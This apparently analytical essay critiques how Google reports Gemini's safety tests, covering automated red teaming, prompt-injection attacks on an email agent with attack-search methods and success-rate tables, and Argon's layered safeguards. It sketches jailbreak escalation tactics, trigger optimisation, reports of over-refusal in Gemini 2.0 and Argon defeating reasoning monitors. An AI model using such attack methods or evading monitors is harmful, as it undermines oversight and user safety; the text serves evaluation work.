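None of the later cards through Gemini 3.8 Flash gives the number. For risks, the Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro cards refer readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. The Gemini 3.5 Flash card refers them to the 3.1 Pro card, and so indirectly to the 3 Pro card. A reader who followed these references in May 2026 would have reached a sentence from November 2025 about a different model.

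Google DeepMind changed the wording with Gemini 3.6 Flash, saying it had made the model more resistant to jailbreaks by enhancing its "Frontier Safety safeguards" against misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cards for 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash repeat that Google is "continually working to improve jailbreak resistance". Google again gives no jailbreak success rate from before or after the changes.

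A jailbreak rate for Gemini 3.6 Flash might not have told us much about its safety training anyway, because some of these safeguards may be outside the model. The only training Google mentions alongside them was meant to minimise refusals of beneficial requests. Thezvi's summary of the Argon card includes no jailbreak figure either, but Argon's separate safety report covers jailbreaks under the heading "Adversarial Robustness".

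## Google's red teaming and held-out tests of Gemini

In red teaming, the attacker tries something else when the model refuses, while a fixed test sends every model the same prompts. Google uses people and models as attackers. The Gemini 2.5 report gives absolute violation rates for only one content-safety test, Google's automated red teaming (ART).

### Gemini against Gemini

Google sets up ART as a game between a group of attackers and the Gemini model under test. The attackers are also Gemini models, which Google steers with written instructions. They write messages in ordinary language and have no access to the target's weights. Other Gemini models, some of them fine-tuned for the job, score each exchange against a goal, such as getting an answer that breaks a content policy. The attackers use the scores to improve their next attempts.

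Suppose an attacker is trying to get bomb instructions from a target model. It first poses as a chemistry student, but the target refuses, and a judge scores the attempt 0. It then asks for a story about a retired bomb-maker, and the target names two ingredients before changing the subject. The judge scores this attempt 0.4, so the attacker drops the student approach and refines the story request.

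Google gives the attackers and judges policy guidelines, trending topics and past escalations as starting material. Policy experts supply some of the guidelines, and Gemini drafts others for people to review. The system can generate thousands of useful examples an hour. Google says the system has uncovered novel problems before release, but doesn't describe any of them.

### What the attackers found

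The Gemini 2.5 report gives automated red teaming (ART) results for five models. "Dangerous content" is one of Google's six content policies and covers the promotion of suicide and instructions for real-world harm.

| Gemini version | Dangerous-content violations | Helpfulness violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 38.3% | 9.5% |
| 1.5 Pro | 43.5% | 8.9% |
| 2.0 Flash | 25.2% | 8.1% |
| 2.5 Flash | 26.9% | 6.6% |
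| 2.5 Pro | 24.3% | 6.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave dangerous answers 44% less often than 1.5 Pro, a drop of 19.2 percentage points. Among the Flash models, all of the improvement came with 2.0 Flash, and 2.5 Flash did slightly worse.

These rates come from attackers who were trying to cause violations and did more of whatever worked, so 24.3% doesn't mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro gives a dangerous answer in about a quarter of ordinary conversations. The rate also depends on how long the attackers kept trying. For example, if their success rate started at 5% and rose by 5 percentage points each round, they would average 15% over five rounds and 25% over nine against the same model.

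Google doesn't give the number of rounds or attempts, or identify the Gemini models that did the attacking. The five rates are comparable only if each target faced equally capable attackers and the same number of rounds and attempts. That seems likely, since the comparison would otherwise have little point, but Google doesn't confirm it.

The drop for the Pro models is surprising because 2.5 Pro's violations on English text in the fixed tests were only 0.9% lower than 1.5 Pro's. One possible reason is that the ART figure covers only dangerous content. Google traced the extra violations on its fixed tests mostly to sexually suggestive and hateful material, which could have hidden an improvement on dangerous content such as bombs and poisons. Another possible reason is that Google trained the newer model on failures ART had found, which would help most when ART was used to test it again.

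Google cites the "consistent reduction" in helpfulness violations, shown in the right-hand column of the table, as a concrete example of ART's impact. Those violations matter for safety because a model could avoid every dangerous answer by refusing everything. Both rates in the table fell between Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, which suggests that the newer model wasn't simply refusing more.

But on the fixed tests, 2.0 Flash was less helpful than 1.5 Flash, and Google says the 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests. ART's helpfulness rate evidently didn't capture much of that problem, so it can't rule out that 2.0 Flash gave fewer dangerous answers partly by refusing more.

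### How new the attacks are

ART is a better test of new attacks than a fixed list of prompts. The attackers write new prompts and respond to the model, so it can't rely on memorised refusals alone. Because Google uses trending topics, some requests may also concern events after the model's training data ends.

However, Google also trains on what ART finds, and lists the rapid creation of training sets among ART's benefits. Red teams exist to provide findings that developers can use this way, and a developer would be hard to defend if it found a thousand working jailbreaks but kept them out of training to keep an experiment clean.

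Training on ART's findings makes later ART scores harder to interpret. Suppose ART finds that Gemini 2.0 gives unsafe replies when a request is framed as a story about a bomb maker, and Google trains Gemini 2.5 on safe replies to such stories. Similar attackers will probably try stories on Gemini 2.5 too, and they will succeed less often. The score could improve entirely because of familiar methods like this one, even if Gemini 2.5 is no better at resisting unfamiliar ones. Google doesn't say how much ART material it used to train Gemini 2.5, or whether it kept any attack strategy out of training.

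The attackers, judges and target may also share blind spots, since they all come from the Gemini family. The attackers can try only disguises that a Gemini model would generate. They also write in natural language, so they don't produce the strings of random text that Beam Search does. If the attackers have had the usual safety training, they may be less likely to write the most harmful prompts.

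A judge with the same blind spots could miss harmful answers, and could miss more as models improve. Suppose the judges catch 90% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's violations but only 60% of 2.5 Pro's, because the newer model's harmful answers are subtler. The true rates would then be about 48% and 41%, and the true improvement would be less than half the published one. False alarms would also change these rates. Fine-tuning the judges and giving them expert-written policies should help, but Google doesn't report how often the judges agree with human graders.

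Google could address much of this by keeping a few attack strategies out of training, adding attackers built on another company's model to its tests, and publishing those results separately. If Gemini 2.5 Pro gave dangerous answers 24% of the time under strategies used in training and 26% under held-out ones, its safety training would look fairly general, but it wouldn't if the held-out figure were 60%.

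Google hasn't published ART rates like these for every later model. Google DeepMind lists ART among its tests of Gemini 3 Pro in the November 2025 card but gives no figures. On a web page for the general public, *Advancing AI safely and responsibly*, Google credits ART with a significant gain against indirect prompt injection, also without a figure.

### Human attackers

Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety*, a guide for developers last updated in November 2024, describes red teaming as attacks by specialists in safety, policy, security and other areas, with less structure than other evaluations. People can try tricks that a Gemini model wouldn't generate, and they can test a new idea, such as a legal riddle, as soon as they think of it. That freedom makes human red teaming a promising source of evidence about new attack methods.

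For Gemini 3 Pro, specialist teams from outside the model's development team searched for violations of the content policies and for other unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind reports that the model met the launch thresholds for child safety and showed "similar or improved" safety on the content policies generally, compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The teams also looked at more problems outside the strictest policies than they had for 2.5 Pro, and found "no egregious concerns".

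"Similar or improved" could describe a tie or a large gain. The card doesn't give violation rates, the number of testers, the hours they spent or the methods they tried.

A violation rate from red teaming might not mean much, because a tester who finds a working trick can raise the rate by repeating it. It would be more useful to know how long the testers took to find the trick and whether Google had seen it before. A model that ten specialists need a month to jailbreak has much stronger defenses than one they can jailbreak in a morning.

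The Argon card of October 2026 seems to be just as brief. thezvi quotes its statement that the red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds" and comments that this wording doesn't make him feel great. His unease is reasonable, since readers who don't know the thresholds can learn little from hearing that the results met them.

### Assurance evaluations

Google uses its assurance evaluations to help decide whether to release a model. The developers get only high-level findings. The results also go to Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews releases, and to product teams, which can add filters where the model is weak. In April 2025, before Google had published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had completed these evaluations before releasing the model.

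In the technical report that followed in June, Google describes the results in words. The Gemini 2.5 models met or improved on the launch thresholds for child safety. They broke content policies less often than the 1.5 and 2.0 families in most modalities (kinds of input such as text, images, audio and video). Violations were relatively more common with images, though Google says the overall rates "remained low".

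These results are better than those from the fixed tests, where Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than 2.0 Flash in all three safety categories. Both could be right, because the assurance evaluations use different prompts and include video and audio, and Google summarises them for the whole family instead of for each model. But the two sets of tests may also conflict on whether 2.5 Flash was less safe than 2.0 Flash, and nobody can check that without the rates.

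Google says it keeps updating the assurance prompts as risks change, which makes strict comparisons between model families difficult. That is a good reason not to draw a trend line from Gemini 1.0 to 2.5, but it doesn't explain why Google leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro's violation rate, which it could report without comparing models.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash tended to break policy slightly more often when their "thinking traces", or written reasoning, were visible. For example, a model might work out in its reasoning how to build a bomb, then refuse to explain it in its answer. If Google's safety training mostly rewarded good final answers, the improvement could easily have carried over only partly to the reasoning. The difference may also arise because a longer text gives the grader more chances to find a violation.

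The other finding comes from tests of unfair bias, in which a model should decline to guess things about a person that a photograph doesn't show. The Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models made fewer such guesses than Gemini 1.5, but they were more likely to guess about people with lighter skin than about people with darker skin. The models had therefore learned to follow the rule unevenly. A small change in a harmful request might expose similar unevenness, although these tests didn't involve jailbreaks.

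### Held-out prompts with familiar disguises

Google's guide for developers gives a sound reason for holding out test data. A model trained on test prompts may do well on them and still fail on "out-of-distribution queries", meaning requests unlike those it trained on. Holding out the prompts prevents high scores that come from training on those same prompts, but the held-out prompts may still resemble the training data.

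Google's guide for other developers recommends testing with a mix of blunt and disguised requests, and says the disguised ones should cover "known strategies to appear benign". Its examples include politeness, misspelling the word "bomb", and a cave scientist who needs explosives for an excavation. Google's own assurance prompts may be more inventive. But if training included the cave scientist, a test prompt about a quarry manager with the same request would hardly be new.

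Feedback from a secret test can make the test more familiar to later models. Suppose the assurance group tells developers that the model does badly on role-play requests about poison, without showing them the prompts. The developers write a few thousand training examples of that kind, as they should. The next model really does improve on the same secret prompts, but role-play about poison is no longer an unfamiliar kind of request.

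Measuring the effect of disguising a request requires a separate test. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate prompts, has a benchmark that scores a system with and without jailbreaks, using the same graders. The difference between the two scores is the system's "resilience gap". If a system answers safely 95% of the time on plain requests and 75% of the time under attack, its gap is 20 points. A Gemini model could do very well on plain requests in Google's assurance tests and still have a gap that large.

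The MLCommons benchmark has a similar problem because it uses jailbreaks that are already public. Developers can train on them, so a small gap might show only that a developer has kept up with published attacks. Testing resistance to new methods requires attacks the developer hasn't seen, which is hard to arrange in public.

The best argument for Google keeping its test prompts secret is that published prompts spread across the web, where a later model may unintentionally train on them. Attackers could also use the prompts that worked. A developer under pressure to launch might be tempted to train on the test, which is harder to do if another team keeps the prompts.

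Google could keep every prompt secret and still publish the number of prompts, the violation rate for each type of disguise, and whether that type appeared in training. Naming a disguise that still works would help attackers a little, but Google could wait to name it until it had fixed the weakness.

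## Google's experiments on training Gemini against prompt injection

Google's model cards describe Gemini's resistance to jailbreaks in words such as "improved", but for indirect prompt injection Google has published success rates for individual attack methods, and it credits a specific kind of training with lowering them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi et al., May 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team attacked its own models, tested defences and trained Gemini on the attacks. A month later, Google published rates for Gemini 2.5 in that model's technical report.

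### The email agent

In Google's email test, Gemini can make two function calls (structured commands that other software carries out). One summarises the user's latest emails, and the other sends an email. Google has Gemini write made-up conversations in which a user mentions private details. In the published results, the private detail is a passport number.

When the user asks for a summary, the text of the attacker's email enters the model's context, which is all the text the model is working from. The user's request and the attacker's instructions are then both tokens in the same context, and a model that is good at following instructions may follow the attacker's.

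Prompt injection is easier to score than content safety, because a program can check whether the passport number went to the attacker's address, whereas deciding whether a speech in a historical novel is hateful takes judgement.

The attacker can't see the conversation, so the same email has to work on many users. Google calls the malicious text a "trigger". The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of conversations in which the trigger extracts the secret.

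### How the attacks search

Writing triggers by hand, testing them on Gemini and revising them is slow, so Google automated the process. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is, so Google also tries to make the automated attacks as strong as possible.

In the Actor Critic method, a model controlled by the attacker writes a trigger, and Gemini returns the probability that the trigger would succeed. The attacker's model rewrites the trigger to raise that probability, and the process repeats until the trigger works well. Beam Search uses the same probability, but it adds random text to a direct instruction instead of rewriting it.

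Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) began as a jailbreak method, and Google adapted it to steal data. An attacking model writes several variations of a trigger, drops the weakest and writes new variations of the rest. It often tries creative scenarios such as role-play. For TAP, Google assumes the attacker can read Gemini's replies but can't see any probabilities.

Seeing the probabilities helps an attacker a lot. Suppose one trigger has a 0.1% chance of success and a small change raises it to 0.4%. In a thousand replies, the first version would succeed about once and the second about four times, so an attacker who saw only the replies would struggle to tell which was better. With the probabilities, the attacker would know after one query for each version, and could keep improving the trigger long before it first succeeded.

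Of these methods, TAP is therefore the closest to what a stranger with an ordinary account could do. The stranger can't see how the victim's assistant responds to the email, but can test the attack on their own account first.

### Old attacks against new defences

Shi and colleagues tested defences against static attacks and then against adaptive ones. Static results can look excellent even when a defence is weak.

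A static ASR can be low partly because of how the attacks were chosen. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 triggers, each with a 10% chance of working on any given model, and success on one model is independent of success on another. About 100 triggers will work on model A. If the attacker keeps those 100 and tries them on model B, about 10 will work. The ASR falls from 100% to 10%, although B is as vulnerable as A. Real triggers transfer better than this, but a trigger chosen because it worked on one system will usually work less well on another.

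An adaptive test removes that advantage by running the search again with the defence in place. Google DeepMind (2025) gives two examples of defences that did well against static attacks but much less well against adaptive ones. Spotlighting marks text from outside sources so that the model can tell it from the user's request. In self-reflection, the model checks its own response for signs of manipulation. Because the search now runs against the defended model, it can find triggers that work despite the markings or the check.

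Other published defences have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used strong adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most of them had found attack success rates near zero.

By this standard, the tests in the Gemini 2.5 report are good. Actor Critic, Beam Search and TAP all query the model under attack while they search for triggers, so they could adapt to whatever Gemini 2.5 had learned in training.

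### Training on the attacks that worked

Google defends Gemini with what it calls adversarial training, or "model hardening". This is again supervised fine-tuning, but with prompts designed to fool the model. Google's automated attackers find triggers that work, and developers use them to build training examples in which the model responds correctly.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of an email about a dentist's appointment, and the email also contains a trigger that has fooled Gemini before. In the example response, the model summarises the appointment and sends nothing. Training makes the model more likely to respond this way and less likely to carry out the theft.

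The model might learn from this to treat everything in an email as information rather than instructions, which is what Google wants and would protect it against triggers of any style. It might instead learn to distrust text that resembles the output of Actor Critic or TAP. Or it might learn never to send an email when asked for a summary, which would stop every attack in this test but wouldn't protect an assistant with a different job.

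Training against prompt injection can also make a model ignore requests it should follow. A user may want Gemini to read an email from a colleague and do what the colleague asks. A model that ignored every request in every email would be safe but couldn't do this. Google DeepMind says that the hardening lowered the ASR without significantly affecting performance on normal tasks.

In the same post, Google claims that the training lets Gemini "innately understand" how to handle evolving attacks, which comes close to claiming that the training generalizes. Google also concedes that no model is completely immune and that determined attackers may still find new weaknesses. It describes its goal as making attacks harder and more expensive.

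### Familiar methods and unfamiliar tools

Shi and colleagues tested Gemini with the same attack methods they had used to train it. They ran those methods from scratch on the trained model, which produced new triggers, but a good result still couldn't show how Gemini would do against a method that wasn't used in training.

A defence might also fail to carry over to a new tool. Suppose Google trained Gemini only on attacks against its email agent, then connected it to a calendar and ran TAP again. If TAP succeeded much more often through the calendar than through email, Gemini would probably have learned something specific to email, though a calendar agent might also be easier to abuse. Such a weakness would matter a good deal because companies keep connecting assistants to more tools, and Google can't build training examples for tools that don't exist yet.

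To test whether the training protects against a new attack method, Google could leave one method out. It could train a model on triggers from Actor Critic and Beam Search, then use TAP to search for weaknesses in it. The protection would have carried over to TAP if TAP succeeded about as often as it does against a model trained on all three methods, and not at all if it succeeded as often as it does against a model with no such training.

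### The rates for Gemini 2.5

In the Gemini 2.5 report, Google gives each method's attack success rate against its 2.0 and 2.5 models, along with the change from Gemini 1.5. Reversing those changes gives the rates for 1.5 Flash and 1.5 Pro. The changes must be in percentage points, because reversing them on that basis gives the same 1.5 Flash rates for all three newer models that use it as their baseline.

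| Attack method | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.2% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 75.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| TAP | 82.2% | 64.8% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 87.8% | 30.8% |
| Highest rate | 96.2% | 75.4% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 99.4% | 63.8% |

The most striking change is in Beam Search, whose success rate fell from 84.4% against 1.5 Flash to 4.2% against 2.5 Flash. But an attacker who can choose a method will use the most successful one, which was Actor Critic against 1.5 Flash, at 96.2%, and is TAP against 2.5 Flash, at 53.6%.

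Beam Search is the best method against both generations of Pro models, and its success rate fell from 99.4% to 63.8%. The attacker's best success rate therefore fell by 42.6 points for Flash and 35.6 points for Pro. Averaging the three methods would make the improvement for Flash look larger, at 54.7 points, because the average includes the full drop for a method that attackers no longer need.

These improvements are real, but an attacker can still succeed more than half the time. The best trigger extracted the passport number in 268 of 500 conversations with 2.5 Flash and 319 of 500 with 2.5 Pro.

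The attacker's best method also depends on access. Actor Critic and Beam Search both need Gemini's probabilities, so an attacker without them is left with TAP, whose success rate fell from 82.2% to 53.6% for Flash and from 87.8% to 30.8% for Pro. That makes 2.5 Pro the harder target for this attacker, although 2.5 Flash is harder for one who has the probabilities.

Google says that 2.5 Pro is less resilient than 2.5 Flash, and takes this as a sign that greater capability still limits what its defences can do. Pro was less resilient against Actor Critic and Beam Search, but it did better than Flash against TAP by almost 23 points, so capability alone can't explain the results.

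Chance can't account for differences this large, at least not chance in the selection of conversations. With 500 conversations and a rate near 50%, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. The luck of the search is harder to assess. Google reports the best trigger that each method found, and a second search with different random text might have found a better one. The 4.2% for Beam Search means that this search, with the computing time Google gave it, came up with nothing good. Google doesn't say in the report how long the searches ran.

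### What the 500 conversations test

Google describes the 500 test conversations as "held-out scenarios", meaning that it did not use them in the search for triggers. The term does not imply that the attacks were unlike those in Gemini's training.

The attacker develops a trigger on one set of conversations and then tests it on 500 others. Suppose a trigger works in 45 of the 50 conversations used to write it but in only 100 of the 500 new ones, which makes its attack success rate (ASR) 20%. It must have relied on details of the first 50, such as the way those users mentioned their passports. A trigger that works in 450 of the new conversations exploits a weakness that doesn't depend on such details.

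So the 500 conversations test whether the attack generalizes, which is a sensible way to measure the danger because a real attacker often won't know what the victim has been discussing. But the conversations would count as held out even if Gemini had trained on thousands of TAP triggers, so they don't test whether the defence generalizes.

So a low success rate can mean either that Gemini is robust or that the trigger was fitted too closely to the conversations it came from. The published rates also don't cover attackers who target one person and don't need a trigger that works on everyone. For example, a jealous ex-husband may know exactly what his former wife has been asking her assistant about, and could write an email that works only in her conversation.

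### How much of the fall came from training

Google says the greater resilience of Gemini 2.5 "is a result of" the adversarial training it added in that generation, but its results for the 2.0 models complicate this explanation.

Actor Critic's success rate fell by 55.4 points between 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash, but 28.2 of those points came with 2.0 Flash, before Google added the training. About half of the improvement on this method therefore came from something else. Beam Search's success rate fell by 80.2 points, 17.2 of them before the training.

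TAP's success rate, by contrast, rose by 16.2 points from 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash, reaching 98.4%. Google attributes the rise to more capable models being better at following the creative scenarios that TAP invents. If so, the still more capable 2.5 Flash should have been at least as easy to fool, but the rate fell by 44.8 points. Measuring the fall from 1.5 Flash instead gives 28.6 points, which would understate what the training achieved.

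I think the training probably caused much of the fall between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. It targeted these methods, and all three became less effective at once. Between 1.5 and 2.0, by contrast, one method became more effective while the others declined.

But much else changed between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5. Gemini 2.5 models reason before they answer, and a model that first writes down what the user asked for may be more likely to notice that a dentist's email shouldn't request a passport number. Reasoning may also lead the model to accept the attacker's scenario. Shi and colleagues compare the two generations but don't include a version of 2.5 without the adversarial training, so how much of the improvement came from that training is a matter of judgement.

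### Filters and rules around the model

Google doesn't rely on the training alone. Its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* credits training on adversarial data with significantly better defences in Gemini 2.5, but also lists protections built around the model, including classifiers that look for malicious instructions, the removal of suspicious links and requests for the user's confirmation.

Google's later *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a more elaborate arrangement for a version of Gemini that browses websites, runs code and works across a user's files. Classifiers scan web pages and emails before they reach the part of the system that plans what to do. The model also runs its own checks as it reads. Fixed rules outside the model then restrict which web addresses Gemini can open or send data to. Google says it needs these rules because "no detector catches every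 injection attempt".

Training protects against a new attack only if the model recognises it, or at least doesn't follow its instructions. A fixed rule against sending data to unknown addresses works just as well on new attacks as on known ones, because it depends only on where the data is going. But data may still leave by a route the rule allows, and blocking every route would leave the assistant much less useful.

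Before launch, Google's red teams hid injections in shared documents, emails and web pages to see whether Gemini would leak private data or get around the confirmation step. Google turns their findings into automated tests that it runs continuously. Google also says it finds and catalogues new kinds of attack on Workspace, its suite of office products, so that it can defend against them before criminals use them.

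Training Gemini against prompt injection is sound security work, and it depends on finding the attacks first. That search is more urgent because Gemini does not reliably resist unfamiliar methods on its own.

### The 0.7% for Gemini 4 Argon

Google's figures looked far better by October 2026. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology news site, reported that Argon carries out hidden instructions in 0.7% of cases. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) identifies the test as the Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. The benchmark uses a particular set of attacks, so the rate for real emails could be higher or lower.

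Google's safety and security report for Argon covers prompt injection in section 6. thezvi calls the model's resistance "world class". According to the executive summary, which he quotes, Argon resisted attacks "in most test scenarios" and significantly outperformed Gemini 3.8 Flash on all the tests. The word "most" suggests that Google ran several kinds of test, and that Argon did worse on some of them than its 0.7% result on Gray Swan's benchmark.

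The 0.7% and the 53.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash may measure different things, so the gap between them is not good evidence that Google has nearly solved the problem in 16 months. For Gemini 2.5, Google took the best trigger it could find and counted how often it worked. A benchmark score is usually an average over many attacks, including weak ones.

The average ASR can be far lower than the ASR of the best attack. If a benchmark has 1,000 attacks, of which seven work every time and the rest never work, the average ASR is 0.7%. But an attacker who finds one of the seven has an ASR of 100%, and can send the same email to everyone who uses the model. The real distribution is surely less extreme, but the average alone can't rule out one like this.

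Whether the attacks adapted to Argon matters at least as much, but Help Net Security doesn't say. A benchmark's attacks are normally fixed in advance, which would make this a static test. Gray Swan also runs live contests. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, describes one where human attackers succeeded against all 13 models they tried. If the benchmark reuses attacks from that contest, which ended months before Argon's release, the attackers tuned them to other models. Argon's low rate would then be partly due to the same effect as in the example of models A and B, where old triggers failed on a model that was no safer.

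The benchmark may still have contained methods that were new to Argon, in which case 0.7% would be encouraging evidence of generalization. But the score could equally come from training on similar attacks, and outsiders can't tell which without a published list of the methods that were absent from Argon's training.

It is also unclear whether external safeguards were active during the prompt injection test. Help Net Security reports that Google switched off the guardrails when outside evaluators measured how well Carbon, Argon's successor, finds and fixes security flaws, but it doesn't report the same for this test. If classifiers were scanning the emails before Argon read them, the 0.7% is partly due to those classifiers.

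A model that resists 99.3% of a respectable set of attacks is still safer than one that doesn't, because many real attackers will copy an attack they found online. But Google itself holds that weak attacks reveal little about a system's vulnerability. Attacks that can't adapt are weak in this sense, and Shi and colleagues had shown that defences can do badly once the attacker can try again.

Carbon resisted every attack on the same benchmark, but it could still fail against others. If the test had 1,000 attacks randomly sampled from a larger collection, seeing no successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3% (a common rule of thumb for 95% confidence is 3 divided by the number of attempts). An adaptive attacker doesn't sample at random, so the benchmark sets no upper limit on that attacker's success rate. Google also says that the newer Gemini 4 Neon has safeguards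 against prompt injection, according to Financial Express' *Google Gemini 4 Neon Launched*. As models approach zero on Gray Swan's benchmark, it will become less useful for telling them apart, and a new search for attacks, like the one Google ran against Gemini 2.5, would be more informative.

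## Jailbreak tests in the Gemini 4 Argon safety report

Section 3.3 of Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, "Misuse Safeguards" (pages 55–62), covers users who want help with a cyberattack or a weapon. This is a different threat from the one in Google's prompt-injection tests, which are about protecting users from attackers.

These safeguards matter more for Argon than they did for earlier Gemini models. In November 2025, Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro reached none of its critical capability levels, so in Google's view a jailbroken Gemini 3 Pro wouldn't add much to a serious attack. In the Argon report's executive summary, which thezvi quotes, Google says it can't rule out that the "unmitigated model", meaning Argon without its protections, is approaching two critical levels for misuse, one for high-impact cyberattacks and one for information about biological threats.

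### Coverage, robustness and severity

Google divides section 3.3 into "Coverage Evaluations" and "Adversarial Robustness". In the Gemini 2.5 report, coverage meant the range of prompts in the training data. Here it probably means the range of undisguised harmful requests that the safeguards catch. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the April version of the policy behind these tests, pairs the same two ideas and suggests that "refusal rate and jailbreak robustness together" can show that attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards.

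The coverage tests cover cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The headings for the robustness tests list only cybersecurity and "Chemical & Biological Harm", so Google seems not to have run separate jailbreak tests for radiological and nuclear requests. That priority is defensible, since Google's summary singles out biological information within CBRN. Harmful manipulation, another misuse risk in Google's framework, has no heading in section 3.3.

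Google starts the robustness tests with about two pages on "How We Evaluate Jailbreak Severity & Robustness". The heading suggests that Google grades how much damage a jailbreak could do as well as how often it works. If so, that is an improvement on reporting only the attack success rate (ASR). Two jailbreaks could have the same ASR even if one gets Argon to repeat a paragraph from a chemistry textbook and the other gets detailed help with any question about pathogens.

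### The public claims about Argon

Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google was strengthening its safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse before the broad release, and that internal and external red teams had tested them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was also testing Argon's safeguards, but the minister gave no results.

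Google released Argon broadly on 13 October. Punto Informatico reported the next day that, in Google's internal evaluations, Argon refuses dangerous requests, such as those for code that exploits a software flaw or for help making biological weapons. It also reported that Google's safeguards block more CBRN prompts than they did with earlier models.

Neither outlet gives a jailbreak success rate or Google's definition of severity. They also don't identify the red teams, or say how long the teams worked or whether Argon's filters were on during the attacks. Section 3.3 may include all of these details. Without them, readers can't check Google's claims about refusals and blocked prompts, or judge how thoroughly the red teams tested Argon.

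Access matters too, because a tester with an ordinary account sees only that a request failed, and may not know what stopped it.

The claim about blocked CBRN prompts is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the safeguards block harmless prompts, such as chemistry homework questions. The word "block" also doesn't make clear whether the model or a filter stopped the prompts.

### What surrounds the trained model

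Google runs several kinds of safeguard while people use Argon, which thezvi lists as classifiers, "introspection probes", fixed text patterns and monitors that read the model's written reasoning. A classifier labels a request or an answer as acceptable or not. A probe checks the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for signs of trouble.

Punto Informatico describes three real-time layers. The first analyses the request and the conversation around it. Components inside the system, most likely the probes, then look for harmful requests that seem innocent. Finally, a monitor follows Argon's reasoning and can cut off a conversation that turns dangerous.

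Probes are promising against new attacks. Even when an attacker disguises a request by changing its wording, Argon must infer what the attacker wants before it can help, and a probe might detect that intent. Testing a probe on disguises absent from its training would also test generalization, but it wouldn't show what Argon itself had learned.

Reasoning monitors should have a similar advantage if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. thezvi reports that Argon can often defeat these monitors when it has a motive to, though it then does worse on hard tasks. That finding may not apply to ordinary jailbreaks, where the user has the motive.

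### How two systems can share a 2% failure rate

Suppose attackers send 1,000 jailbreaks to system A. Its model yields to 400 of them, or 40%. A filter stops 95% of those 400, which leaves 20 successful attacks. The end-to-end ASR, measured on the whole system, is 2%:

0.40 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.02

System B's model is much more robust. Only 4% of the same attacks succeed against it, but its filter stops just half of those, so its end-to-end ASR is also 2%.

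The two systems can respond very differently to new attacks. The table shows what happens if someone finds a disguise that the filter never detects, or one that always works on the model but leaves the filter as effective as before.

| System | Familiar attacks | New attack that the filter misses | New attack that always fools the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: weak model, strong filter | 2% | 40% | 5% |
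| B: strong model, weak filter | 2% | 4% | 50% |

If Google published only an end-to-end ASR of 2% for Argon, readers couldn't tell which of the two systems it resembled.

A score for the filter alone doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on which attacks the developer counts. Suppose a filter stops 95% of 1,000 attacks and misses 50. If those 50 are all among the 400 that beat the model, the system fails on 5% of attacks, compared with 2% if the misses were spread evenly. If they are all among the 600 that the model refuses anyway, the system fails on none. The 5% case is plausible when the filter is itself a language model with the same weaknesses.

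A developer can avoid this ambiguity by testing the model separately. The *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026), from the AI company xAI, describes a jailbreak test "for the underlying model". The test measures whether single-message jailbreak templates make Grok answer requests it would otherwise have refused. It is fairly weak because the templates are fixed and private, but xAI at least states which part of the system it tested. Google could also test Argon's underlying model separately and publish that result beside the end-to-end rate.

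### The version without cyber guardrails

Google's arrangement for security researchers raises the same question about where Argon's protection comes from. Through its Fairwind Program, Google gives trusted defenders a version of Argon without cyber guardrails, and its internal teams can use that version too. Defenders often need the same help as attackers. For example, either might ask Argon to demonstrate that a flaw in hospital software is exploitable.

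Help Net Security doesn't report what Google removed to make this version. If Google only turned off the filters and Argon then did this work, the trained model itself must refuse little of it. The filters would then be the main protection against cyber misuse in the version ordinary customers use. If Google instead trained a separate version to refuse less, the standard Argon might still have strong refusals.

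### What Google measured for Gemini 3 Pro

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is mostly about dangerous capabilities and gives numbers for many of its results. In cybersecurity, for example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate an attack from start to finish.

For CBRN threats, experts tried to extract information that would help an attacker more than a web search. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time. Its answers on biological, chemical and radiological threats lacked usable detail, while those on nuclear threats were generally accurate and actionable but contained little new information.

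Capability results like these don't show whether the model's safeguards work. Google doesn't say in the report whether the CBRN experts tested Gemini 3 Pro with its usual refusals and filters in place. Google's complaints about missing detail and novelty suggest that the model answered but lacked the knowledge, though safety training might also lead a model to leave out details.

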